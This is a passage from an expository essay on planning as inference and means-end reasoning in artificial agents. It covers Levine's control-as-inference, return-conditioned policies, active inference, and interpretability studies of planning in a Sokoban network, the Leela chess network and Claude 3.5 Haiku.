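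In 2026, researchers were still finding limits on an agent's ability to approve changes to itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies what an agent can verify about such a change, using programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. It also discusses the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a machine that would rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the change was worthwhile.

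Coding agents that now edit their own code don't wait for such a proof. They usually keep the modifications that score best on software engineering tests. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score can be a poor predictor of how well it will keep improving itself. They therefore looked for a measure based on an agent's descendants, which uses evidence of how successors have done in place of the missing proof.

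## An agent whose goal is entered as evidence

Outside mathematics, an agent that waits for proof that an action will work may never act, because taxis get stuck in traffic and boxes slip when a robot pushes them. An agent that works with probabilities can plan in a way that seems to need no means-end rule.

Suppose a friend boards the 9:00 train and finds Ann already in her seat. He knows that taxis usually reach the station in time and the bus usually doesn't, so he concludes that she probably took a taxi. Ann could have used the same inference at home to choose how to travel. She would suppose that she had caught the train, work out how she had probably got to the station, and then go that way. Researchers call this *planning as inference* or *control as inference*. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is the basis of several methods of training by reward and of some techniques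 for running language models.

The only rule of reasoning here is Bayes's theorem, which specifies how to revise probabilities given evidence. The friend on the train uses it too, and he isn't planning anything. If it could also lead Ann to leave the house, one rule would serve for both belief and action, as cognitivists about practical reason hope.

### Levine's optimality variable

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts from a model of states, actions and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward r(s, a) scores the action a in the state s. Levine then adds a variable O, which is 1 if the action is optimal and 0 if it isn't, and defines its probability by the reward:

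p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

The vertical bar means "given", and exp(r) is e raised to the power r. Rewards must be zero or negative because no probability can be greater than 1, but we can always ensure this by subtracting the largest reward from all of them. An action with a reward of 0 is then certain to count as optimal, and an action with a reward of −1 has a 37% chance.

The planner now enters O = 1 as if someone had observed it. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of each action in the light of this observation:

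p(a | s, O = 1) = p(O = 1 | s, a) × p(a | s) / p(O = 1 | s)

The term p(a | s) is the *prior*, the probability of the action before we take the goal into account, and the result is the *posterior*. Levine gives every action the same prior. To plan several steps, we enter O = 1 for each one. If the result of each action is certain, the most probable sequence of actions is the one with the highest total reward, so finding it is a form of ordinary planning.

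### Taxi or bus

Suppose Ann is equally likely to take a taxi or the bus. A taxi gets her to the train in time with probability 0.9, and the bus with probability 0.3. Let O = 1 mean that she catches the train. (In Levine's terms, the rewards are the natural logarithms of 0.9 and 0.3, about −0.11 and −1.20.)

- She takes a taxi and catches the train: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- She takes the bus and catches the train: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
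- She took a taxi, given that she caught the train: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75
- She took the bus, given that she caught the train: 0.15 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.25

Bayes's theorem does not determine how Ann should use the last two numbers. She could sample from the posterior, taking a taxi on about three mornings out of four and the bus on the rest. She would then catch the train 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of the time. If she always took a taxi, she would catch it 90% of the time. The posterior correctly gives the probability that she took a taxi or the bus, given that she caught the train, but she wanted to know which would give her the best chance of catching it.

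Ann could instead do whatever the posterior makes most probable, which here means always taking a taxi. But this rule can recommend the worse option if she usually chooses it. If she takes the bus nine days out of ten, the products become 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the taxi and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for the bus. Given that she caught the train, she probably took the bus, because she nearly always does. Levine's equal priors remove this problem, but the designer has to choose them, since Bayes's theorem doesn't require them.

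Levine also describes a setting called the *temperature*, α, which divides every reward. With α = ½, the taxi's 0.9 becomes 0.81 and the bus's 0.3 becomes 0.09, so the posterior for the taxi rises to 90%. As α approaches 0, sampling approaches always taking a taxi. At higher temperatures, an agent that samples pursues a slightly different aim, which Levine identifies as reward plus *entropy*, a measure of how varied its actions are. Varying its actions can help an agent that is still learning, because it keeps trying alternatives, but it doesn't help Ann, who only wants to catch her train.

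We can enter the choice rule as evidence too, by having Ann also suppose that she went by the most reliable route. The posterior for the taxi is then 100%. But Ann could be certain of this and still not call a taxi, just as Green's program could prove that a sequence of pushes would work and still not move the box. Something has to pass the result of the inference to whatever controls her actions.

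The agent also has to keep the supposed observation separate from the real ones. If a robot stored "the box is at d" among its camera reports, it would conclude that the box was already there and would not push it.

### Confusing luck with means

Now suppose Ann can choose between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 2 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. She would like 2, so she asks, "What did I do, given that I got 2?" Only the gamble pays 2, so she concludes with certainty that she gambled, whatever her prior. But the expected value of the gamble is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, a fifth of the sure reward.

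The inference is correct, because everyone who gets 2 has gambled. Ann's mistake is to treat gambling as a way of getting 2, when nine gamblers in ten get nothing. By supposing that she got 2, she also supposed that the gamble paid off, but she can choose only whether to gamble.

Asking only about a reward of 2 is a crude way to use the method, since it ignores every other reward. Levine's formulation takes all the rewards into account, but he shows that exact inference still favours risky actions when their results depend on chance. This happens because entering O = 1 changes the probabilities of everything that led up to it, including events outside the agent's control, so the agent in effect plans as if it could influence the gamble. Levine corrects this by holding the probabilities of events the agent can't control at their true values and letting only the agent's choices change.

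For Ann's choice with equal priors, exact inference weights the sure reward by exp(1/α) and the gamble by 0.1 × exp(2/α) + 0.9. Holding the chances fixed changes only the gamble's weight, which becomes exp(0.2/α) because the gamble then counts just for its expected value.

| Temperature α | Probability of gambling, exact inference | Probability of gambling, chances held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 31% |
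| 0.25 | 85% | 4% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Lowering the temperature made Ann take the taxi, but under exact inference it makes her gamble. It helps only once the designer has specified which events she controls. Any belief about means includes a distinction between what an agent can do and what happens to it, but Bayes's theorem treats both alike, as variables with probabilities.

In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024) found that researchers had used "planning as inference" for several different calculations. They argue that planning is a distinct type of inference, and that the types earlier researchers used are adequate only where chance plays a small part.

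### Asking a network for a high score

Some artificial agents choose actions by answering a question much like Ann's about getting 2. The best known is the Decision Transformer (2021). Its designers trained a neural network on records of past attempts at a task, labelling each step with the total reward that followed it, called the return. The network learned to predict the next action from the return, the current state and earlier events. To use the system, someone enters a high return, and the system carries out the actions the network predicts. Researchers call such a system a *return-conditioned policy*, where a policy is any rule for choosing actions.

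Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that these agents mistake actions that succeeded by luck for reliable ways to reach a goal. Their gambling task has three actions, which appear equally often in the records. One always pays 1, and another pays 1 half of the time but loses 2.5 on average. Of the recorded attempts that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and a third took the losing one. An agent that imitates these attempts therefore averages 1 × ⅔ − 2.5 × ⅓ = −0.17. More data would not help, because the agent has already learned the proportions correctly. The problem had gone unnoticed because most of the standard tests involved little or no chance.

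Paster and colleagues also proved that such an agent can reliably achieve exactly those goals for which, once we know what the agent did, we can infer nothing more about how chance events turned out from the fact that it succeeded. Getting 2 fails this test, because if we know that Ann gambled and got 2, we can infer that she won the gamble. Their method, ESPER, therefore groups past attempts so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help to predict the chance events in it, then labels each attempt with its group's average return. Ann's gambles would form a group with an average of 0.2, and her sure rewards a group with an average of 1. If she asks what she did, given that she did something that earns 1 on average, the answer is that she took the sure reward.

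On the gambling task, where the best possible average is 1, Paster and colleagues report −0.02 for the ordinary return-conditioned agent and 1.0 for ESPER. A method called CQL, which estimates the value of each action, also scored 1.0. In Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, the ordinary agent scored 0.80, CQL 0.61 and ESPER 0.99. So conditioning on an outcome can work very well if the agent can bring that outcome about.

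*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a more general result, also from 2022. Return-conditioned policies are guaranteed to be optimal only if the environment has almost no randomness, the records cover expert behaviour, and each return corresponds to a single best action. Methods that estimate the value of actions require weaker conditions. They can also combine the first half of one recorded attempt with the second half of another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a return-conditioned policy may have difficulty doing this if the whole path was never recorded.

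Luck can also come from the opponent, since a player may have scored well only because the other side played badly. A later version of the Decision Transformer conditions on the return an agent would get against a worst-case opponent. But *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that this figure is accurate only in games without chance.

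### What imitating success achieves

Even so, Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exactly imitating successful attempts never lowers the chance of success, as long as "success" means what we really want. To find the proportional improvement in a single choice, we divide the standard deviation of the actions' chances of success by their average chance, then square the result. For Ann's taxi and bus, this is (0.3 / 0.6)² = 0.25, which matches the rise in her chance of catching the train from 60% to 75%.

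When the actions are almost equally good, entering the goal as evidence barely improves the agent's success rate. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that starts by choosing between them at random goes from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.50005, while always choosing the better action would give 0.505.

Ann can improve her policy by repeating the procedure, using each posterior as her next prior. Her probability of taking a taxi rises from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. However, Russo notes that the method doesn't force an agent to try new actions, so an agent that settles on a poor policy too early may stop improving.

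Russo also explains why demanding a very high return backfires. In a simulated choice among a hundred actions, one reliably returns about 0.9, while the rest average 0.5 but vary a lot. If we count any return above a moderately high threshold as a success, the reliable action is the most likely to succeed. If we raise the threshold too far, a success instead indicates a volatile action, because only those ever return that much.

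We can avoid this by dividing each payoff by the largest possible one and using the result as the chance that the attempt counts as a success. For Ann, the sure reward then counts as a success half the time and the gamble a tenth of the time. With equal priors, the posterior for the sure reward is 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%. This favors the right option, but Ann still gambles one time in six if she samples her choice from the posterior.

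Language model developers use the same procedure when they fine-tune a model on its own successful answers. Russo observes that luck in the environment isn't a problem there, since each word the model chooses is simply added to the text.

### Preferences written as predictions

In these methods the agent only supposes that it has reached its goal. *Active inference* goes further by making the goal part of what the agent predicts. It belongs to predictive processing, a theory of the mind on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error. According to *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, a system can reduce the error by revising its model to fit the input or by acting to make the input fit its predictions.

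Suppose Ann predicts that she will be on the 9:00 train and notices at 8:30 that she is still in her chair. She could remove the conflict by predicting instead that she will miss the train. She will leave the house only if she keeps the prediction and changes the facts. According to the theory, she does this if her prediction has enough *precision*, which is roughly the weight that a system gives to a prediction or to incoming evidence.

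This avoids a difficulty for cognitivists. On their account, Cara's evidence that she wouldn't register gave her a reason to stop believing that she would sit the exam. But a prediction that persists despite the evidence and makes itself come true behaves much more like a desire than a belief.

Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether goals are beliefs. If they are, a theory of the mind could use very few kinds of mental state. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020) warns that such theories may leave key elements of thought and behaviour unexplained. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe a version of predictive processing that keeps beliefs and desires apart. They think predictive processing cannot both use few kinds of mental state and fully explain agency.

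Ann's case favours keeping predictions and preferences separate. If she learns that the taxi drivers are on strike, she should think it less likely that calling a taxi will get her to the train, but she shouldn't want to catch the train any less. So an active inference model of Ann needs two sets of probabilities, one for the likely outcomes of each plan and one for what she prefers, and the news should change only the first. We can call both sets beliefs, but the model still has to use them differently.

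The model also needs a way to get from these probabilities to a plan. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) writes active inference's planning in the same form as Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku's, which averages over what the agent doesn't control and finds the policy that maximises the result. If π is Ann's probability of taking a taxi, the best policy is the value of π that maximises 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π), which is π = 1. She therefore takes a taxi every morning, because the calculation now includes the instruction to maximise over her own actions.

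### Ratoff's comparison with cognitivism

In *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, Ratoff (2023) compares this kind of planning with cognitivism. Most cognitivists reduce only parts of practical reason to reasoning about what is true, but Ratoff tries to reduce all of it, including desires. On his view, a person who works out the means to an end treats the end as something observed and infers its most likely cause. He cites the neuroscientist Karl Friston's slogan that "value is evidence" and says that predictive processing seems to imply his own view, though he acknowledges that not everyone who works on the theory agrees.

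In his example, you predict at midday that you will eat a burrito. The most likely cause would be walking to the food truck and buying one, so you infer that you will do that. The most likely cause of your walking is that your muscles contract in a certain sequence, so you unconsciously predict those contractions, and this prediction makes them happen.

The last step in Ratoff's account has to be a direct causal connection from a prediction to a muscle, not an inference, and not every prediction can have that connection. He imagines a scientist making your arm twitch by stimulating it. You can predict the next twitch, but your prediction doesn't cause it. Ratoff therefore says that the only prediction that moves your muscles is that they are about to contract *because of this very prediction*. But this describes which predictions can move us, and a person could believe the description without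 having any predictions that can move them.

He places a similar restriction on reasons. Evidence can be a reason for doing something only if it is evidence that you will do it as an end or a means, and that you will do it because of that evidence. You may expect from experience that you will offend your host at a party, but that is no reason to offend him.

Opponents doubt that any such restriction could turn predictions into decisions. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that what you will do and what to do are separate questions that depend on different considerations. For example, a father playing chess with his daughter might expect to lose because she is the better player, or decide to lose because it would cheer her up. Levine's planner isn't open to this objection, because it uses the mathematics of evidence to compare actions and involves no claim to have evidence that it will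 succeed.

Ratoff's view faces a further difficulty when two means are equally good. If Ann could take either of two identical taxis, her evidence doesn't favour the prediction that she will take the left one, so it seems she should make no prediction and stay where she is. Ratoff suggests that the evidence is never perfectly balanced. An agent that samples from the posterior avoids this problem, because its rule for choosing isn't a rule about what to believe.

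Ann's evidence also includes her habits. If she nearly always takes the bus, the most likely cause of her catching the train is that she took the bus. Ratoff could reply that she also has a lifetime's evidence that she chooses the means she thinks will work. Most people may have such evidence, but only because they have been taking the means to their ends all along. Dreier's Ann never has, so all her evidence indicates that she will stay in her chair, and she will predict this if she reasons well.

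## A network that learned to push boxes

McCarthy put a means-end principle on a list of premises, and Levine added a rule for choosing actions to Bayes's theorem. Both decided how the agent would get from its goal to an action. Nobody decided this for DRC(3,3), a neural network that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers trained it with rewards and only later examined its internals to find out how it chooses its moves.

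In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and has to get four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level impossible to complete.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design. The network has three layers, each of which runs three times before every move. Each layer contains 32 *channels*, each a grid of activations with one number for every square of the board. The network updates these numbers using *kernels*, small blocks of weights that combine the activations at a square and its eight neighbours. It applies the same kernels at every square. The activations carry over from one move to the next, so the network can continue a computation it began earlier.

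During training, the network earns points for completing a level and for pushing a box onto a target, and loses points for pushing a box off a target and for every step it takes. The training program doesn't give the network the rules of the game, a procedure for searching through possible moves, or examples of good play. The network can learn without wanting points, because the training program changes its weights directly. Dreier's Ann, by contrast, could learn from a coach's instructions only if she already responded to them in some way.

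### Evidence from how it plays

Guez and colleagues asked how we should describe a network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. They took what they called a behaviourist approach, judging planning by its effects instead of by the mechanism that produces them.

After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen test levels. A network whose structure imitated a search through a tree of possible moves solved 57%, and one whose structure imitated another standard planning method solved 56%. So building in more of a planner's structure didn't help here. DRC(3,3) had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

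In the most suggestive test, Guez and colleagues gave the network extra time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the board stayed the same. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. It also reports that when the network fails a level it would have solved with the extra steps, it pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the way for the other boxes.

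We would expect these results from a planner, but they don't show what the network does with the time. A large collection of learned reactions might also produce good play, and some of those reactions might need several steps to settle. To rule this out, we have to look for the plan itself.

### Finding a plan in the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Bush and colleagues trained their own copy of DRC(3,3) and looked for two pieces of information about each square of the board:

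- *Agent approach direction*: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't.
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't.

Both are facts about the future. To find out whether the network represents them, Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from the network's activations. Probes that used the activations for a block of nine squares did little better than probes that used a single square, so the researchers mostly used the single-square kind.

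A probe might predict where a box will go by computing the answer from the board's layout, which is often enough to make a good guess. So Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the raw picture of the board. The probes trained on the network's activations did far better, which suggests that the network had already done most of the computation needed for the prediction.

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, which usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once, which resembles bidirectional search. In some levels, a route first ran into an obstacle and then changed, or the network reassigned a box to a different target. When the network had to stand still for five steps, the arrows became more accurate predictions of its later actions.

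Bush and colleagues then changed the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour would change with it. They made levels with a short and a long route to the same place, where the agent normally takes the short one. For each possible answer, such as "right" or "never", a probe has learned a list of 32 numbers. Adding these numbers to the activations at a square pushes the network towards representing that answer. They added the numbers for "never" along the short route and the numbers for a direction at the start of the long one.

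In levels where the agent had to walk one way or the other, it solved the level by the long route 94.6%, 90.1% or 98.8% of the time, depending on which of the three layers was changed. With random lists of numbers of a similar size, it did so between 28% and 34% of the time on average, though the results varied widely from one list to another. In levels where the agent had to push a box along one of two routes, the success rates were 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6%, compared with 31.5%, 30.9% and 4.1% for random numbers.

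The researchers marked the short route as closed inside the network and supplied one step of the long route, and the network filled in the rest. A friend might similarly tell Ann that the usual road to the station is shut and that she should turn left at the gate. This helps only if she can work out the rest of the journey.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary difficult levels. They tried to redirect a box in each of the three other possible directions, and in 82.5% of cases at least one attempt worked. When they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

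### How the weights extend a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and looked for the mechanism that makes the plan. They found the plan in individual channels, so they didn't need probes to read it. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. They call such channels *path channels*. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others the more distant future, so the network can store two plans for the same square if two boxes will pass through it at different times.

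The network starts a path with kernels that respond to the picture of the board, which put activation next to boxes and targets. *Plan extension kernels* then lengthen the path, one square at a time. A simplified example with a single row of squares shows how this works. Suppose there is a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. Let R(x) be the activation for "push right from square x". At each update, the network calculates:

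new R(x) = R(x) + w × R(x − 1) + w × R(x + 1) + s(x)

The number w is a fixed weight, and s(x) is a signal from the picture that is negative where a path should stop. The term with R(x − 1) extends a path forward from the box, and the term with R(x + 1) extends one backward from the target. With w = ½, the first update looks like this:

| | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (target) |
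|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one update | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |

The two ends have met, and the activations now represent a complete plan to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The stop signal at the target cancels the ½ that square 5 would have received from square 4. Without that signal, the plan would be to push the box past the target.

Suppose there is a wall on square 3. The signal s(3) is strongly negative, so R(3) becomes negative. At the next update, the same two terms that extended the path lower R(2) and R(4), and the path begins to disappear, starting at the obstacle and moving backwards. In the real network, this lets another route develop instead. Separate kernels extend paths around corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, but they are weaker than the kernels that extend paths straight ahead. If two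 routes compete at a square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

The values of R are activations, which differ from board to board and change as the agent moves, while the weight w stays the same throughout. So the plan is data, and the step that extends it is in the weights. If w were 0, squares 2 and 3 would stay at 0 however many updates we ran. We could fill them in ourselves, but then we would be doing the network's planning for it, much as the coach made Harry's inferences for him.

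Other kernels turn the plan into a move. They pick out the part of the plan at the agent's current square, copy the resulting direction across the whole board, and pass it to the output. Training gave this network weights for both making a plan and carrying it out, whereas Green's program produced a plan without moving the box.

The kernels also include beliefs about means, if we want to call them that. Activation in the "box right" channel spreads along the row because pushing a box right from square 2 puts it on square 3. In ACT-R, practice can turn a stored fact about which key lands a plane into part of a production rule, but this network never had a stored fact. If someone changed the game so that walking into a box pushed it two squares, we couldn't correct the network by giving it the new rule and would have to change its weights.

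### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues sorted the three layers' 96 channels into 59 path channels and 37 others. They then erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute what it could from the board. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the others reduced it by 10.5%. Part of this difference might have come from the larger number of path channels, so they also erased just 37 randomly chosen path channels. The reduction was still 41.3%.

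They also changed the activations to try to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| Channels changed | How often the agent took another action as intended |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied across the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box paths and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning, because those channels come just before the output and changing them is almost the same as setting the agent's move directly. The score for box paths is more informative, because the network still has to turn a changed path into a move. Agent paths scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included the other cases too. The earlier probes had scored 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

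Other tests damaged one part of the mechanism and checked for a particular fault. When the researchers removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. When they forced the negative activation at a wall to be positive, the network tried to connect its path through the wall. They repeated the second test on cases from 512 levels where a plan had weakened next to a negative square. Making that square positive stopped the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

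The mechanism also explained why the network failed on large boards. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and on a much larger one its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain and extend the plan by a constant, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 board. Their main text gives the constant as 1.4, but 1.2 is probably correct, because their appendix reports that 1.2 solved the board and that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop.

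This repair changed how the agent gets from its information to a plan without changing the information. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had found that on another kind of large board, with a long zigzag path, the network failed at sizes of 16 by 16 and above. Giving it more time to look at the same board didn't help because the activation still faded. With stronger kernels, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25.

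The account is incomplete. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the channels. They can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes its plan. They studied one trained network in detail and used an automatic method to look for the same structures in four others trained from different random weights. They found path channels and plan extension kernels in all four, and direct competition between directions in most. Networks with other designs, or trained on other games, may work differently.

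### Following a rule and conforming to it

A driver who sees a 30 mph sign and slows down is following the speed limit, while one whose old van can't go faster than 30 conforms to the limit without following it. Likewise, an agent might take the means to its ends because it represents the means-end principle and is guided by it, or it might only behave as the principle requires.

The network conforms to the principle much of the time, since it does what will get boxes onto targets. It even seems to take steps to improve its own planning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. Making it stand still for six steps first removed about three-quarters of these early circles, which suggests that it usually walks in circles to gain time to plan. But this doesn't show that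 it represents extra time as a means to a better plan. Training could have produced the habit because networks that walked in circles when their plans were unfinished scored more points.

The network is more like Devitt and Roberts's mechanical calculator than the van. Nothing inside the van corresponds to the speed limit, but the calculator's parts carry out the steps of addition, and a broken part would produce a predictable kind of mistake. Similarly, the network's kernels connect boxes to targets, and damaging them in particular ways produces the faults we would expect. For example, making a single negative number positive causes the network to plan through walls. A list of memorised moves could give the same moves on familiar boards, but it wouldn't develop this fault.

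One kind of evidence that the network also *represents* the means-end principle would be a pattern of activations that other parts of the network use whenever they go from an end to a means. Changing this pattern should change how the network makes that step on every board, without affecting its information about where things are. Nobody has reported such a pattern, though the channels that researchers couldn't interpret might conceivably contain one. Erasing what those and the other non-path channels had stored did only modest damage, but the network could have recomputed some of it immediately.

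Another kind of evidence would come from cases where following the principle and running the kernels lead to different behaviour. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues tried this with a different rule, "take the shorter route". The network usually conforms to this rule, and has an incentive to do so because each step is penalised. They set up a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and filled in most of each route in the network's activations. When they left two squares to complete on each route, the network chose the longer one. When they left three on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. So the network tends to take the route that joins up first, without comparing lengths. On an ordinary board, this is usually the shorter route.

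The obvious test of whether the network follows the means-end principle would be to give it a new end, since someone who follows the principle can apply it to ends she has never had before. Suppose we wanted the network to clear boxes off targets instead of pushing them on. We could show it a board with boxes on targets, but this would give it only their positions. The goal of moving boxes to targets is in the network's weights, which start paths at boxes and targets whatever we would like the agent to do. It isn't among the activations, as "want(at(I, airport))" was among McCarthy's sentences. Retraining the network with a different reward would give it another combining rule for another end. Its present rule seems to cover only boxes and targets, whereas the means-end principle covers any end.

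The network runs its weights as a computer runs a program. Researchers can read the kernels and describe what they contain, so one could object that the weights represent the means-end principle, or at least its application to Sokoban. But only the researchers treat the weights as data. Even if someone found a means-end principle in the activations of this or another network, some of the weights would still have to act on it, or it would have no more effect than the conditionals in Achilles's notebook.

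### Look-ahead in a chess network

Similar mechanisms may exist in networks with quite different designs. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that suggests moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program also searches explicitly through possible continuations, but the paper examines the network without this search. Planning is easier to study in chess than in language models, because people have written chess programs by hand and know what kind of reasoning to look for.

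DRC(3,3) learned from reward alone, but this network learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of the program. It could have done so by learning what good moves tend to look like, without considering what would happen next.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. For each one, they made a slightly altered board, for instance by adding a piece. They ran the network on both boards and copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. The square where the player would land on her next turn, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the middle layers typically reduced the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most sensitive of the squares with no special role reduced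 it only to about 37%.

They also found a part of the network that often carries information from that future square back to the square of the first move. Blocking this one connection had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The backward transfer of information resembles the way DRC(3,3) extends a path backward from a target, in that information about a later step helps to determine an earlier one.

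Jenner and colleagues didn't work out the exact procedure, and they studied only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move the same chess network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network had the correct move at an intermediate layer but didn't play it. Nearly half of these puzzles lead to checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and found that the look-ahead was still working. The network's estimate of who is winning was also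 better for the correct move than for the one it played in 97% of cases.

The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, often with a sacrifice, and the network tended to replace them with quieter moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers had learned a general preference for safe play, which is usually sensible but misses the win in these positions. When they adjusted the activations to weaken that preference, the network played the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. The network's failure is much like Cara's failure to register for her exam, if her combining rule was intact and something interfered with it. We can only guess at what interfered in Cara's case, but the researchers could test their suspicion about the network by weakening the preference.

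## Language models that choose a word before they reach it

Training fixed one kind of end in the box-pushing network's weights, but a language model can have a different end in every sentence. It writes one *token* (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. When it writes a rhyming couplet, the second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first. The model could write most of that line without regard to the rhyme and look for a suitable word at the last moment, or it could choose the last word first and then choose earlier words that lead up to it. In that case, the last word would be its end and the earlier words would be the means.

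Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a word before reaching it. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then translated the model's activations into *features*, each usually active for one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

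The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so "like a starving" disappeared along with "rabbit". They also found that the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable.

In another test, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In some of these lines, the earlier words lead up to the new ending. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In others, such as a line about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green", they don't. The injected feature determined the last word in both examples, but it clearly helped to choose the earlier words only in the first.

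Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some features or the model doesn't always plan. They also chose their published examples from the minority of cases they could explain well.

### Two conditions

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned these findings into a definition of *latent planning*, which is planning inside a language model that the model doesn't write out in its text. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

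- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to write that word later on, and not just as the next token.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit.

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Texas". A representation of "Austin" may already be active at the word "Texas" and may cause the model to write "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" after "Texas" no matter which city was the capital, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

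The forward condition requires the representation to work as an end, at least in the sense that it brings about what it represents. The backward condition requires that end to determine the means, which is the means-end step. Hanna and Ameisen could therefore test for each condition separately.

### "A" or "an"

The simplest test uses unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which would naturally end with "an accountant". The model has to write the article first, but the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun.

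Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time. Among the other three, accuracy on "an" rose steadily with size, but only the largest exceeded 80%.

In that model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and they activated other features that promote "an". To check that these connections mattered, the researchers made two changes:

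- Where a model had answered correctly, they set its planning features to zero. It became less likely to write "an", but its use of "a" hardly changed.
- Where a model had answered wrongly, they multiplied its planning features by five. It became much more likely to write "an", and this worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters too.

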